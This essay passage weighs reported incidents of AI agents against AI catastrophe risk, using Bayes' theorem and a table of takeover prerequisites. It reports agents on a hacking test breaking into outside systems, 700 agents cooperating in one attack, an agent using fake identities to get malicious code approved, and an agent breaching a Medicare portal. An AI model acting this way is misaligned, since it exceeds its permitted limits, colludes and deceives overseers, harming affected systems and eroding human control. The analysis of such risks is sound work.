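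Agents are more likely to cheat, cooperate secretly and break into other people's computers if developers can't reliably control them, so the incidents are evidence of poor control. Poor control makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose for illustration that such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' theorem, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent, someone at 0.38 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and someone at 0.01 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

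The right factor could be much closer to 1, because agents might misbehave like this in many worlds where people fix the problem in time. The example also shows why the incidents haven't ended the disagreement. People who respond to them in exactly the same way will remain as far apart as they started.

The break-ins don't similarly support the mirror-image hypothesis, that some AI will destroy humanity because people took precautions. That hypothesis gives no reason to expect agents to cheat on a hacking test. Nor do the incidents support Roko's basilisk, since no agent punished anyone for failing to help create it. Evidence like this breaks whatever symmetry there was between the fear of losing control of AI and its invented opposite.

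The evidence still covers only part of the way to extinction:

| What a catastrophe might require | Evidence from the incidents |
|---|---|
| Agents act against their developers' wishes | Strong: they broke into outside systems |
| Agents cooperate with one another | Strong: 700 joined one attack |
| Agents deceive people | Some: in a British government test, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code approved |
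| Agents stay hidden and active inside an AI company for a long time | Little |
| Agents defeat a determined effort to stop them | None |
| Agents are able to kill everyone, and do so | None |

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report, was more alarmed than this table might suggest. In a passage that Moody quotes, she compares the attack with the cheating seen six months earlier and writes that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was judging the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and she expected that within six months they would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Her opinion deserves attention because she investigated the attack, but nobody can measure half of a takeover, and a takeover wouldn't necessarily mean extinction.

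Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because he thinks the word makes software sound like a person and obscures the important issues. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses another incident, where an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a "coming machine god" is making it worse.

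Better security would help, whatever one thinks about extinction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what the researchers had asked them to do. But the fear of losing control doesn't depend on an AI hating anyone. The AI in the paperclip story kills people because they are in the way of its task, and agents that ignore limits to score well on a test are a small example of the same problem.

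People should worry less if later agents have more opportunities to cheat and take fewer of them, since that will be evidence that developers are learning to control their systems, and worry more if the break-ins become more frequent and harder to detect. These tests are unlikely to make an AI that punishes precautions more or less believable, because that hypothesis doesn't predict how they will turn out.
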